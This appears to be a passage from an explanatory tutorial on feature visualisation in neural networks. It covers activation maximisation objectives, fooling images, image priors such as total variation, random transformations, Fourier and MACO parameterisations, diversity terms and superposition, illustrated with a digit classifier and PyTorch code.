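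According to *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, a copy of the code, the program maximises the norm of a layer's activations by setting the gradient at each neuron equal to that neuron's activation, which is the derivative of half its square. A neuron with an activation of 3 has three times as much influence on the next step as a neuron with an activation of 1, and a neuron with an activation of 0 has none. The squares should come from the values after ReLU, as in the table, because using the values before ReLU would also reward large negative values, which ReLU stops from reaching the rest of the network.

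Because this objective doesn't favour any particular channel in advance, the starting image largely determines what appears. In the pictures by Mordvintsev and colleagues, towers and pagodas tended to appear on horizons, and birds and insects in leaves. The objective gives an impression of the kinds of feature a layer contains, but can't show what an individual neuron responds to.

### Logit, probability and log-probability

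For an output class, a researcher can maximise the logit, the probability or the logarithm of the probability. Increasing the logit does not always increase the probability, because the logits of the other classes also change during the search.

The logit S_c is the simplest case. Its derivative with respect to itself is always 1, and its derivative with respect to any other logit is 0. For the log-probability, taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

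log P_c = S_c − log(exp(S_0) + … + exp(S_9))

The derivative of log Σ_i exp(S_i) with respect to a logit S_j is exp(S_j) / Σ_i exp(S_i), which is P_j. The derivative of log P_c is therefore 1 − P_c with respect to S_c and −P_j with respect to the logit S_j of any other class. Since P_c is the exponential of log P_c, the chain rule multiplies both derivatives by P_c, giving P_c(1 − P_c) and −P_c P_j.

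Take a classifier with only three classes and let the first be the target. The table gives the derivative of each objective with respect to the target's own logit:

| Logits | Probability of the target | Logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 10, 0) | 0.000045 | 1 | 0.000045 | 0.99995 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.33 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| (10, 0, 0) | 0.99991 | 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00009 |

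In the first row, the classifier assigns almost all the probability to the wrong class. A search that maximises the target's probability with a fixed step size would barely move, because the gradient of the probability is about 22,000 times smaller than that of the log-probability. In the last row, the target's probability is already close to 1. Both gradients are almost zero, so a search using either one nearly stops, while a search that maximises the logit keeps adding evidence for the class.

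A class can have a high probability without much evidence for it, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. For example, the logits (10, 0, 0) and (1, −9, −9) give the same probabilities. Zhu and Cangelosi therefore chose to maximise logits instead of probabilities.

Experience with photographs also favours logits. Simonyan and colleagues tried maximising the probability as well, but the class was not prominent in the resulting images. They had expected this, because the search can raise the probability by lowering the other classes' scores. *Feature Visualization* also reports better-looking images from logits, but mentions another possible explanation, that softmax may be harder to optimise. It reports that maximising an equivalent of the log-probability worked no better than maximising the probability itself.

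The derivatives probably explain that result. The gradient of the probability is P_c times the gradient of the log-probability, so for any image the two point in the same direction and differ only in length. Adam largely cancels differences in length, as does any program that normalises the gradient. The logit's gradient points in a different direction because it has no terms for the other classes. This makes the explanation by Simonyan and colleagues more plausible but doesn't prove it, because a search for a high probability also loses most of its gradient once the probability is close to 1.

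The log-probability is still a common choice. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines the prototype of a class as the image that maximises the log-probability of that class minus a penalty on the image's norm. *Feature Visualization* acknowledges that maximising probabilities can work well if a generative model keeps the images realistic.

### Evidence that several classes share

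Maximising one class's logit may also raise the logits of similar classes. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises both hartebeest and impala, two kinds of antelope. An image that maximises the "hartebeest" output is likely to activate "impala" strongly too, and may even activate it more strongly than "hartebeest".

The same can happen with a 3 and an 8, which both have two curves on the right. With the same logits as before, 5 for "3", 3 for "8" and 0 for the rest, "3" has a probability of about 84%. Adding ink to a shared curve might raise both logits by 2, while erasing ink on the left, where an 8 closes its loops, might raise "3" by 1 and lower "8" by 1. Adding ink raises the logit of "3" more, to 7 instead of 6, but it raises the probability of "3" only to about 88%, while erasing ink raises it to 96%. A search for the highest probability or log-probability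 would therefore erase ink.

Training a classifier normally reduces a loss that depends only on the probabilities, which depend only on differences between logits. If a pattern raised all ten logits equally, the loss wouldn't change, so training wouldn't directly remove this effect. A search for the input with the highest logit could then produce the pattern, even though it doesn't help the classifier tell digits apart.

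A contrastive objective rewards an image for activating the target more than competing units. The probability and the log-probability are both contrastive, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that a researcher can also apply softmax across the units of a hidden layer to find an input that activates one unit and not the others. A simpler option for two classes is to maximise the difference between their logits, such as S_3 − S_8. The derivatives of this difference with respect to the two logits are always 1 and −1, so the search doesn't slow down once the network favours "3".

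Researchers can also check whether an optimised input is specific to its unit. Erhan and colleagues fed each optimised input back into the network and recorded how strongly every unit responded. Most inputs activated their own unit much more than they activated others. However, the researchers first adjusted the responses to remove the effect of units that are active for very many inputs, so the comparison can't show how much those units responded.

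Nguyen and colleagues consider selective images easier to interpret, because they contain only features that belong to the chosen unit. This clearly helps with the two antelopes, since the image should show what separates a hartebeest from an impala. But a contrastive search gains little or nothing by including features that the two classes share, even if the network relies on them to recognise both. An image that maximises S_3 − S_8 could consist mainly of blank paper on the left, where an 8 would have ink, and contain little that a person would recognise as a 3.

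## Why the raw result is noise, and the constraints that make it legible

The loop in the previous section requires only a high activation and pixel values between 0 and 1. An image can meet both requirements without looking like anything. *Feature Visualization* reports that plain gradient ascent gives noise even with a carefully tuned step size. The image fills with high-frequency patterns, which change from one pixel to the next. A long search also brings out some of what the neuron detects, but the high-frequency patterns dominate.

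To get a legible picture, researchers add an image prior, which steers the search towards some images and away from others. The choice of prior affects the result so much that most research on feature visualisation has been about it.

### Images that fool a digit classifier

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, showed how little an image can resemble a digit and still be confidently classified as one. They used a version of LeNet with ReLUs that had a 0.94% error rate on MNIST. They had hoped to produce recognisable digits.

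The digit experiments used an evolutionary algorithm instead of the gradient. It makes random changes to a population of images and keeps, for each of the ten digits, the image with the highest probability so far. In one version, all 784 pixels start as random grey values and change independently. Within 50 generations, every run produced images for all ten digits that looked like television static but that LeNet classified with at least 99.99% confidence.

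In another version, a small formula computes each pixel's grey value from its coordinates, which favours symmetry and repetition. The same kind of formula had produced recognisable pictures on a website where people selected the images. When LeNet selected them, the images again reached 99.99% confidence within a few generations, and again nobody would have called them digits. They did contain some clues, since images for "1" tended to have vertical bars and images for "2" a horizontal bar in the lower half.

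A class gets a probability of 99.99% if its logit is 11.4 above the other nine and those are equal, so the logit itself need not be high. The experiments prove that unrecognisable images with near-certain labels exist, but not that gradient ascent on a digit classifier would find them. Nguyen and colleagues did use gradient ascent on AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs, and reached 99.99% with mostly unrecognisable images.

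They also tried to make LeNet resist fooling images by retraining it with an eleventh class for them. The class began with 6,000 images and gained 1,000 in each further round. They then evolved new fooling images against each retrained network. Across fourteen retrained networks, the median confidence in these new images ranged from 73% to 99.97%, and for the last network it was 99.15%. By then almost a quarter of the training images were fooling images. Retraining worked much better for photographs, where one round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that artificial patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits.

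Only some of the images exploit one particular network. Two LeNets that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to 46% of the images evolved for one of them, and both were at least 99% confident about 27%.

### Why the search finds noise

A classifier has to divide all possible images among its classes. Even with only black and white pixels, there are 2^784 possible images of 28×28 pixels, or about 10^236, and MNIST has 60,000 for training. Nguyen and colleagues think the region a classifier assigns to a digit is far larger than the region that real examples of it occupy. A search can therefore end up far from any real example, where training never corrected the network's answers.

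A filter with two weights shows how this can favour fine patterns. Suppose that in every training image the two neighbouring pixels under the filter have the same value x. Filters with weights (1, 1) and (4, −2) both output 2x, so they give the same training loss. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, because the pixels are equal, so the difference between the weights keeps its random initial value. But for the input (1, 0), the first filter outputs 1 and the second outputs 4. Activation maximisation on the second filter would return (1, 0), whose activation of 4 is twice the highest any training image could give. Real handwriting has edges, so neighbouring pixels sometimes differ and training constrains the difference between the weights, but less tightly than it constrains their sum.

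Small effects also add up over many pixels. If the gradient of a logit has magnitude 0.05 at each of 784 pixels, changing every pixel by 0.1 in the right direction raises the logit by about 3.9, even if the changes don't form a shape.

*Feature Visualization* identifies another cause in the network's architecture. Pooling and strided convolutions, whose filters move more than one pixel at a time, create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Suppose that max-pooling in the digit classifier always passes the gradient to the top left position of each 2×2 block. Each pixel in the middle of the image affects a 5×5 group of outputs in a first-layer channel. Depending on whether the pixel's row and column are odd or even, 9, 6 or 4 of those 25 outputs pass a gradient back. Neighbouring pixels therefore get gradients of systematically different sizes, even if the neuron has no preference between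 them. In a real image, the position of the maximum varies from block to block, which makes the pattern less regular.

It is also possible that the network uses fine patterns. Zhu and Cangelosi cite research in which networks classified new images correctly with the help of high-frequency features that people don't notice. *Feature Visualization* says that nobody fully understands where the patterns come from, and *Probing the Probes* (2025) still reports that naive optimisation often produces them. If the noise comes from the route that the gradient takes, the remedies remove an artefact, but if it reflects what the network computes, they also hide part of that computation.

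### Penalties and blurring

The most direct way to include a prior is to subtract a penalty R from the activation:

x* = arg max (a(x) − λR(x))

The number λ sets how much the penalty counts.

**Norm penalties.** If R is the squared norm ‖x‖², each step shrinks every pixel by a fixed fraction, so a pixel stays well away from zero only if the neuron's gradient keeps restoring it. Nguyen and colleagues tried this on AlexNet by multiplying the image by 0.99 at every step. The results were more recognisable, and the average confidence was still 98.6%. Penalising the sum of absolute pixel values instead shrinks every pixel by the same amount, so faint ones drop to exactly zero. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) uses such a penalty to favour dark backgrounds, which would also suit MNIST because its background is 0.

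Both penalties ignore how the pixels are arranged. In a 4×4 patch, a checkerboard has eight inked pixels and a squared norm of 8, the same as a solid block of eight.

The total variation penalty adds up the absolute differences between all horizontally and vertically neighbouring pixels. A 4×4 patch has 12 horizontal and 12 vertical pairs. In a checkerboard, every pair differs by 1, so the total variation is 24. A vertical bar one pixel wide in the interior of the patch differs from its neighbours on both sides in each of the four rows, which gives 8. A uniform patch scores 0.

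The total variation of a pure black-and-white shape is the length of its outline, excluding any part along the edge of the image. A stroke therefore remains if it raises the activation by more than λ times the length of its outline. The penalty removes speckle, but *Feature Visualization* points out that penalising high frequencies also discourages real edges.

**Blurring.** A program can also blur the image slightly at each step. Suppose each pixel in a row becomes half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. One blur turns an alternating row (0, 1, 0, 1) into an even grey of 0.5, but a stroke three pixels wide (0, 1, 1, 1, 0) only softens to 0.25, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.25. A bilateral filter, which averages mainly over neighbours of similar brightness, keeps more of the edge.

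Blurring works on the image directly, so its strength doesn't depend on the step size. When Nguyen and colleagues took smaller steps with slightly stronger blurring, the prior had far more influence. For many classes, the network's confidence then never reached 99%, although some of the images became clearer.

### Random shifts and rotations

A program can shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each pass through the network, instead of penalising it. The search then maximises the average activation over many of these small changes. A pattern that produces a high activation only when every pixel is in exactly the right place loses most of its advantage.

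The filter with weights (4, −2) shows the effect. On an alternating row of pixels it outputs 4, but after a shift of one pixel it sees (0, 1) and outputs −2, so the average is 1. An evenly inked row gives 2 wherever it lies. The table compares the two rows under different constraints. For the penalties, it counts only the two pixels under the filter:

| Constraint | Alternating row | Even row |
|---|---|---|
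| None | 4 | 2 |
| Squared norm, λ = 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Total variation, λ = 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Blurring | 1 | 2 |
| Random shift of 0 or 1 pixel | 1 | 2 |

Three of the constraints reverse the preference. The norm penalty makes it stronger, because the even row contains more ink.

According to *Feature Visualization*, even small transformations work very well, especially together with something that restrains high frequencies in general.

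### Changing the coordinates of the search

A grey image is also a sum of waves of different fineness and direction, and the Fourier transform calculates how much of each wave the image contains. A program can adjust these amounts, called Fourier coefficients, and compute the pixels from them:

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

Here z holds the adjustable numbers, w holds a fixed weight for each wave, ⊙ multiplies each number by its weight, and F⁻¹ turns the result into pixels.

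Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so a change to one pixel alone is unnatural. A photograph's Fourier coefficients are roughly uncorrelated, and its broad waves are much stronger than its fine ones. *Feature Visualization* chooses w to even out this difference in strength. If w is inversely proportional to a wave's fineness, and Adam moves all the numbers in z by about the same amount, a wave ten times as fine grows ten times more slowly in the image. For colour photographs, a further change of coordinates removes the correlations between red, green and blue.

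This method isn't strictly a penalty, because every image remains possible and the same images have the highest activations. It changes only the direction of each step, and therefore which peak the search is likely to reach. Olah and his co-authors couldn't tell whether it merely gets to the same place faster, but they found that it reduced high frequencies when they switched off all other constraints.

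Their standard recipe combines Fourier coordinates with random transformations. The 2,560 Adam steps of size 0.05 mentioned earlier adjust z, and the program transforms the image at every step in the order shown below. Their network, GoogLeNet, takes photographs of 224×224 pixels, eight times as wide as a digit, so distances in pixels have to shrink by the same factor:

| Transformation | Photographs | 28×28 digits |
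|---|---|---|
| Padding around the image | 16 pixels | 2 pixels |
| Random shift | Up to 16 pixels | Up to 2 pixels |
| Random scaling | 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05 | The same |
| Random rotation | Whole degrees from −5 to 5 | The same |
| Second random shift | Up to 8 pixels | Up to 1 pixel |
| Cropping | Removes the padding | The same |

This kind of recipe is still in use. *SALVE* (2025) combines padding, shifts, scaling, rotation and cropping with penalties on the norm and the total variation.

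### Constraints for the digit classifier

A shift of 16 pixels would push most of a digit's strokes out of the image. Even smaller shifts need care because the network was trained only on centred digits. A shift of one or two pixels is enough to disrupt a checkerboard. A rotation of 5 degrees moves a point that is ten pixels from the centre by about 0.9 pixels. Mirroring, which is often harmless with photographs, would turn a 3 into something that isn't a digit.

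The program below searches for an image of a "3" with random transformations and a total variation penalty. It reuses the network, image and optimiser from the earlier loop, and leaves out the second shift:

```python
import random
import torchvision.transforms.functional as TF

for step in range(500):
    optimiser.zero_grad()
    moved = TF.affine(
        image,
        angle=random.uniform(-5, 5),                  # degrees
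        translate=[random.randint(-2, 2), random.randint(-2, 2)],
        scale=random.uniform(0.95, 1.05),
        shear=[0.0, 0.0],
        interpolation=TF.InterpolationMode.BILINEAR)  # gaps become blank
    tv = ((image[..., 1:, :] - image[..., :-1, :]).abs().sum()
        + (image[..., :, 1:] - image[..., :, :-1]).abs().sum())
    objective = net(moved)[0, 3] - 0.05 * tv          # logit minus penalty
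    objective.backward()
    optimiser.step()
    with torch.no_grad():
        image.clamp_(0, 1)                            # range of real digits
```

The factor of 0.05 is a starting point. A bar 20 pixels tall and 3 wide has 46 differing pairs of neighbouring pixels, which gives a penalty of 2.3 in logit units. A checkerboard over the whole image has 1,512 such pairs and a penalty of about 76. If the result is blank, the factor is too high for this network, and if speckle remains, it is too low. The final activation should come from the unshifted image without the penalty, since `objective` combines the activation and the penalty.

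Clipping keeps each pixel's value in the range found in real digits, but doesn't constrain how those values are arranged. If the image is stored as Fourier coefficients, a program can't clip them in the same way, but it can pass the computed image through a sigmoid, which maps every number to a value between 0 and 1.

### Searching through a generator

Penalties and transformations mostly affect small neighbourhoods of pixels, so an image generated for "bell pepper" may contain several scattered pieces of pepper instead of a whole one. Nguyen and colleagues suggest two possible reasons in their survey. The network may have learned only local details, such as shiny green skin, or it may be easier to add another detail than to arrange a whole object when the search changes each pixel separately.

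A generator moves many pixels at once. This is a second network G that turns a short list of numbers, h, into an image. The researcher trains it on real images first and then searches for the best list:

h* = arg max (a(G(h)) − R(h))

The gradient passes back through the classifier and then through the generator to h. In the version the survey describes, h has 4,096 numbers, and the generator learned to rebuild photographs from compressed descriptions. The resulting images had more natural colours and more coherent objects than those from earlier methods, although the survey calls this a subjective judgement. However, the generated images varied little and resembled the nine real images that activated the same unit most.

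For the digit classifier, a generator trained on MNIST would draw strokes of the right width in the right place, and changing one of its input numbers might bend a whole curve. It probably couldn't draw static.

### One update rule for all of them

The survey brings these methods together by treating the search as a way of drawing images from a probability distribution. Let p(x) be the probability of an image x before we consider the neuron, and p(c|x) the probability that the network gives to class c for that image. The product p(x) · p(c|x) is high for images that are both likely and typical of the class. To draw from it, a program repeats the step

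xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ · ∂log p(c|xₜ)/∂xₜ + ε₂ · ∂log p(xₜ)/∂xₜ + noise

The first added term moves the image towards the class. The ε₂ term moves it towards images that are likely in general, and the random noise, with standard deviation ε₃, keeps the search from settling on a single image. For a hidden neuron, a softmax across its layer replaces the class probability.

With ε₂ and ε₃ at zero, only the step towards the class remains. This is unconstrained ascent, which in effect assumes that every image, including static, is equally likely. If p(x) is a bell curve around zero for each pixel, the gradient of log p(x) is proportional to −x, so the ε₂ term shrinks the image a little at each step, as the squared norm penalty does. A total variation penalty corresponds to a p(x) proportional to exp(−λ · TV). With λ = 0.5, the 4×4 bar is about 3,000 times as likely as the checkerboard, since exp(0.5 ·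 16) ≈ 3,000. With a generator, h replaces x in the rule.

The survey counts random shifts among the simple versions of p(x), but they fit that description less well than the others, because a shift changes how the program measures the activation and doesn't assign a probability to the image.

Most methods leave out the noise, so the search climbs to the most probable image, which can be very atypical. If 784 pixels each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most probable image is all zeros, with a norm of 0, whereas nearly all images drawn from the distribution have a norm close to √784 = 28. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) make this objection to activation maximisation with penalties in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. They add that the resulting image mixes the preferences of the neuron with those of the penalty.

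### MACO

The 2017 recipe works less well on larger, newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, applied it to a vision transformer and found that the resulting images had much more high-frequency energy than photographs do. They did not see this in older networks such as LeNet, so a small digit classifier may not need their magnitude constraint.

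The remedy, MACO, uses the fact that each Fourier coefficient has a magnitude, which gives the strength of a wave, and a phase, which gives its position. MACO fixes all the magnitudes r at their average over a collection of natural images and searches only over the phases φ:

x = F⁻¹(r · exp(iφ))

Fine waves can therefore never become stronger than in an average photograph. The search can only change where the waves line up to form edges and shapes. Fel and colleagues let the phase vary because, in experiments on human vision, people recognised objects mainly by phase. The method takes 256 steps and needs no penalty factor. It uses only two random transformations, cropping and added noise.

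Fixing the magnitudes also fixes the norm of the image, which Erhan and colleagues held constant in 2009, but MACO is much stricter because it fixes the strength of each wave separately. On digits, this would give every ideal image the same total amount of ink, even though a 1 normally needs much less than a 0, because the coefficient of the flattest "wave" is the sum of all pixels.

Fel and colleagues compared 500 images per method on three networks. On all three, MACO's images were closer to real photographs of their class than the Fourier recipe's, though sometimes only slightly. On one common measure of distance, the scores for a ResNet were 313 for MACO and 318 for the Fourier recipe. The difference was larger when six other classifiers labelled the images. For the same ResNet, they assigned the intended class to between 82% and 97% of MACO's images, compared with 20% to 64% of the Fourier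 recipe's.

They also ran an experiment with 174 people. Participants were shown two copies of a photograph with different parts covered, and chose which copy would activate an output unit more. People who had first seen MACO's images for that unit chose correctly more often than those who had seen images from the Fourier recipe. The Fourier group did not do significantly better than people who had seen no images.

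### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods use more information about real images. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) starts with reference images, either photographs of a class or the patches that activate a hidden neuron most. It then searches for an image whose activations have a similar distribution in several layers, rather than one that maximises the activation.

VITAL compares two distributions by sorting each channel's activations and matching them by rank. If a channel has the activations 5, 0 and 3 for the new image and 0, 1 and 4 for a reference image, the search pulls the 5 towards 4 and the 3 towards 1, and leaves the 0 unchanged. This discourages images that repeat one feature everywhere, because they would have too many high activations. For hidden neurons, VITAL also weights each activation by how much it contributes to the neuron, so that grass behind a bird counts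 for less when the neuron detects beaks.

The network under study, a ResNet50, assigned 99.9% of VITAL's images to the intended class, compared with 29% for MACO and 21% for the Fourier recipe. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, correctly classified 67% of VITAL's images and 13% of MACO's, compared with 69% of real photographs. VITAL also got the best ratings in a study with 58 people. But MACO did far worse in this comparison than in its own paper, where other classifiers recognised most of the images it made for a similar network. Image size and other settings differed between the two papers, so neither set of percentages is a good measure of the method in general.

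VITAL shows what the reference images have in common in the network's internal representation. If a neuron responds most to something those images lack, matching them won't reveal it.

Zhou and colleagues keep the activation as the target but sample images instead of searching for a maximum. They give each image a probability proportional to p(x) · exp(βa(x)), where p(x) is the prior and a(x) is the activation. With β = 0 this is the prior alone, and otherwise each extra unit of activation multiplies an image's probability by exp(β). The prior is a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image in many small steps, and the gradient of the activation adjusts each step. On 100 features of a large vision network, the activations were about as high as MACO's. Four people rated how clearly each set of images showed a common idea, on a scale from 1 to 4, and the averages were 2.9 for the new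 method and 1.9 for MACO. The new method's main drawback is that it is slower and uses more memory.

Two other methods rely on generators even more heavily. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes a fixed diffusion model generate an image that strongly activates the neuron. *Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao and Wang, 2026) trains a generator together with measured activations, and can then produce preferred images by editing the generator's code, without a new search for each image.

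### What a strong prior costs

*Feature Visualization* arranges the methods on a scale from using no prior, which produces noise, to searching through real images, which has the weaknesses of dataset examples. The closer a method is to searching real images, the more natural its images look, but the harder it is to know whether a visible detail comes from the network or from the prior.

Suppose a faulty digit classifier recognises a 3 only by ink in the lower right and blank paper in the lower left. With a weak prior, the search would probably return a smudge in the lower right, which looks little like a 3 but shows what the classifier detects. If the search used a generator that can draw only digits, it would return a tidy 3, including an upper curve that the classifier ignores. An image prior built from real 3s would hide the fault even better.

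Making images more realistic can also lower the activation the search was meant to maximise. When Fel and colleagues removed the transparency mask, the cropping and the noise from MACO one by one, the average logit rose from 5.1 to 11.7, but the images looked less like real photographs. They acknowledge that an image may have to depart from natural image statistics to reveal a spurious feature. Zhou and colleagues likewise warn that their prior may miss evidence that matters to the network but doesn't look natural.

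A generator is not always as restrictive as this suggests. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues reports that their generator, though trained on ordinary photographs, could also produce blurred images, cut-up images and images with swapped colour channels. This makes it less likely that the generator made every result look like an ordinary photograph, but it doesn't show where a particular detail came from.

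One control is to run the same procedure on a network with random weights, as *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (2025) does for a vision transformer. Patterns that appear there too can't come from learning. For the digit classifier, this takes only an untrained copy of the network. If a generator draws a neat 3 for that copy too, the neatness is not evidence about the trained network. Two other checks are to repeat the search with a weaker prior and to erase the detail in question, as with the bar of the 7 earlier. Erasing the upper curve of the tidy 3 would leave the faulty classifier's logit unchanged.

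## Neurons that respond to more than one thing

Each run of activation maximisation produces one image, whatever prior it uses. If a neuron responds to several kinds of image, a single run leaves most of them out. Three hypothetical cases in the digit classifier show what it can miss.

Some people draw a short bar across the stem of a 7 and others don't, so the output for "7" has to respond to both forms. The two forms are facets of one concept, and the preferred input may show only one of them.

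A channel in the second convolution might respond both to the top bar of a 7 and to the loop at the bottom of a 6. Nothing obvious connects the two, so this channel would be polysemantic. If the search happened to return a bar, we would wrongly call the channel a bar detector.

The network might also recognise a closed loop without having a neuron for it. One channel could respond to curves that bulge left and another to curves that bulge right, and activity in both would indicate a loop. A researcher who looked at each channel's preferred input separately would see only half-loops and might never find the whole loop.

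Whether a neuron is polysemantic or responds to several facets of one concept depends partly on the observer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes polysemantic neurons as responding strongly to concepts that seem unrelated to people, and adds that networks may represent concepts for which people have no words. A neuron that looks polysemantic may therefore detect a single property that nobody has thought of.

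### Starting the search from clusters of real images

Because different random starts often lead to similar images, repeating the search with new noise seldom reveals a second facet. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, used real photographs to choose the starting points. For each output of a network much like AlexNet, they followed four steps:

1. Run the roughly 1,300 training images of the class through the network and record the 4,096 activations of the last hidden layer for each.
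2. Reduce each list to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images vary most, and then to two with t-SNE, which places similar images close together on a plane.
3. Divide the points into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 images nearest to the centre of each cluster, pixel by pixel, and start activation maximisation from that average.

The "grocery store" output produced rows of fruit from one starting image and a shop front from another. The "bell pepper" output produced peppers of different colours, alone or in groups. For each hidden neuron, the researchers took the 1,000 images or patches that activated it most, from a set of 50,000 images, and clustered them. Neurons in the first two layers had no noticeable facets. From the third layer on, the facets differed more in deeper layers, at first in details such as rotation and colour and later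 in the whole scene.

For the digit classifier, we could cluster the training images of 7s by their 256 pooled activations. If one cluster held mostly crossed 7s, its average would be a blurred 7 with a crossbar. If we started the search from that average, a crossbar in the final image would be only weak evidence that the network responds to crossbars, because the starting image already had one. Erasing the crossbar and computing the logit again would show whether the network responds to it.

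The starting image doesn't always determine the result. When Nguyen and colleagues started from a photograph of a stuffed pepper, the search produced a whole pepper. The network may never have linked stuffing with the pepper class, or whole peppers may be so common in the training data that the search drifts towards them. For one hidden neuron, starting images of a photocopier and a truck both turned into a yellow dog.

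The researcher also has to choose the number of clusters, which can make it hard to tell facets from polysemanticity. One hidden neuron gave an image that looked like a mixture of a turtle and a scuba diver. The 15 photographs that activated it most also included whales and sharks. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that the neuron might detect "something underwater", but they couldn't rule out that their clusters had mixed several separate facets, even after trying two attribution methods.

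### Optimising several images together

*Feature Visualization* gets variety without using a dataset. The program optimises several images at once and adds a diversity term, which penalises them for resembling one another. It measures resemblance through the channels that are active together. For each image, it computes a Gram matrix G, whose entry for channels i and j is

G_ij = Σ over all positions (x, y) of aᵢ(x, y) · aⱼ(x, y)

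Writing the matrix as one long list, vec(G), the diversity term for images p and q is

C = − Σ_p Σ_{q≠p} vec(G_p) · vec(G_q) / (‖vec(G_p)‖ ‖vec(G_q)‖)

Each fraction is the cosine of the angle between two lists. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Suppose a layer has two channels, and one image activates only channel 1, with a value of 2 at one position. Its list is (4, 0, 0, 0). An image that activates only channel 2, with a value of 3, has the list (0, 0, 0, 9), so its cosine with the first image is 0. An image that activates both channels with a value of 1 at the same position has the list (1, 1, 1, 1), and its cosine with the first image is 4 / (4 · 2) = 0.5.

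The Gram matrix sums over all positions, so moving a pattern within the image barely changes the matrix. Drawing the same stroke in four different places therefore can't satisfy the term.

In the digit classifier, these lines optimise four images for channel 5, with the hook from the earlier loop:

```python
import torch.nn.functional as F

images = torch.rand(4, 1, 28, 28, requires_grad=True)  # give these to the optimiser

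# inside the loop, after net(images):
acts = stored["conv2"].relu().flatten(2)         # 4 images × 16 channels × 64 positions
gram = (acts @ acts.transpose(1, 2)).flatten(1)  # 4 lists of 256 numbers
gram = F.normalize(gram, dim=1)                  # each list now has norm 1
similarity = (gram @ gram.T).sum() - 4           # leave out each image with itself
objective = (stored["conv2"][:, 5].mean(dim=(1, 2)).sum()
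             - weight * similarity)
```

One channel of GoogLeNet shows why this is useful. An ordinary search produced an image with eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the channel detected the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards, but all had the texture of fur. The dataset examples broadly confirmed that the channel responds to fur. They also included a spoon that resembled fur in colour and texture.

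*Feature Visualization* describes a channel in a later layer that responds to cat faces, fox faces and the bodies of cars. The diversity term produces the different images, but a person has to judge whether they have anything in common to decide whether such a channel is polysemantic.

The term can also add details that are irrelevant to the neuron. *Feature Visualization* warns that eyes, for example, may appear simply because they make the images less alike. The term's weight therefore matters, and *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) set it separately for each unit. A larger weight hinders the search for a high activation, so more steps are needed. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of channels, since the Gram matrix has 256 entries for 16 channels and 262,144 for 512. One batch of images took between two and 90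 minutes on a graphics card.

### Directions in activation space

To find the closed loop from the third imaginary case, we have to search for a combination of neurons. At one position in the second convolution, the sixteen channels give sixteen numbers, which we can treat as a point in a sixteen-dimensional activation space. Each neuron is one axis of this space. A combination of neurons is a direction v, and the search maximises

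v · a = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + v₁₆a₁₆

In the code, `(stored["conv2"][0, :, 4, 4] * v).sum()` replaces the single activation. If v is 1 for channel 5 and 0 elsewhere, the search is the same as before.

For the loop, v would have about 0.71 for each of the two curve channels and 0 for the others. The weighted sum can be high even when only one of the two is active. Activations of (6, 0) and (3, 3) both give about 4.2. If the other channels are at 0, multiplying the sum by the cosine of the angle between v and the activations lowers the value for (6, 0) to 3 and leaves the value for (3, 3) unchanged.

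*Feature Visualization* gives an example from GoogLeNet, where adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron produced a black-and-white mosaic. It also reports a disagreement about whether single neurons are more meaningful than other directions. Szegedy and colleagues found that random directions seemed just as meaningful, and if so, there would be little reason to study neurons in particular.

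Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested this with images in which people had labelled the pixels belonging to 1,197 concepts. For each channel, they marked the places where its activation was in its top 0.5% and compared these with the labels. The score for each concept was the area of overlap divided by the total area the two covered. A channel counted as a detector if its score for a concept exceeded 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of 100 pixels each that share only 8 would pass, with a score of 8/192 ≈ 0.042.

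They then replaced the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random, mutually perpendicular directions. This rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it exactly. But the number of different concepts that had a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports the same experiment on two more networks, again with a significant drop.

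*Feature Visualization* reports experience broadly consistent with both findings, since random directions often look interpretable, but less often than neurons do. ReLU may be part of the reason, because it acts on each neuron separately and so gives the axes a special role during training.

A neuron can be easier to interpret than a random direction, but other directions may be easier still. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) reports directions in convolutional networks that are more intuitively meaningful than individual neurons, according to an automated measure checked against human judgements.

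### More features than neurons

A layer with 16 channels has only 16 perpendicular directions, but handwriting may contain more than 16 useful features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Olah and colleagues, 2022) studies the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving the features directions that are not quite perpendicular.

Three features can share two neurons in this way. Let the values before ReLU be (0.5, 0.87) for a top bar, (−1, 0) for a diagonal stroke and (0.5, −0.87) for a lower loop, so that the three directions are 120 degrees apart. To read off a feature, the next layer can take the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and apply ReLU. If only the bar is present, the dot product is 1 for the bar and −0.5 for each of the others, which ReLU turns into 0.

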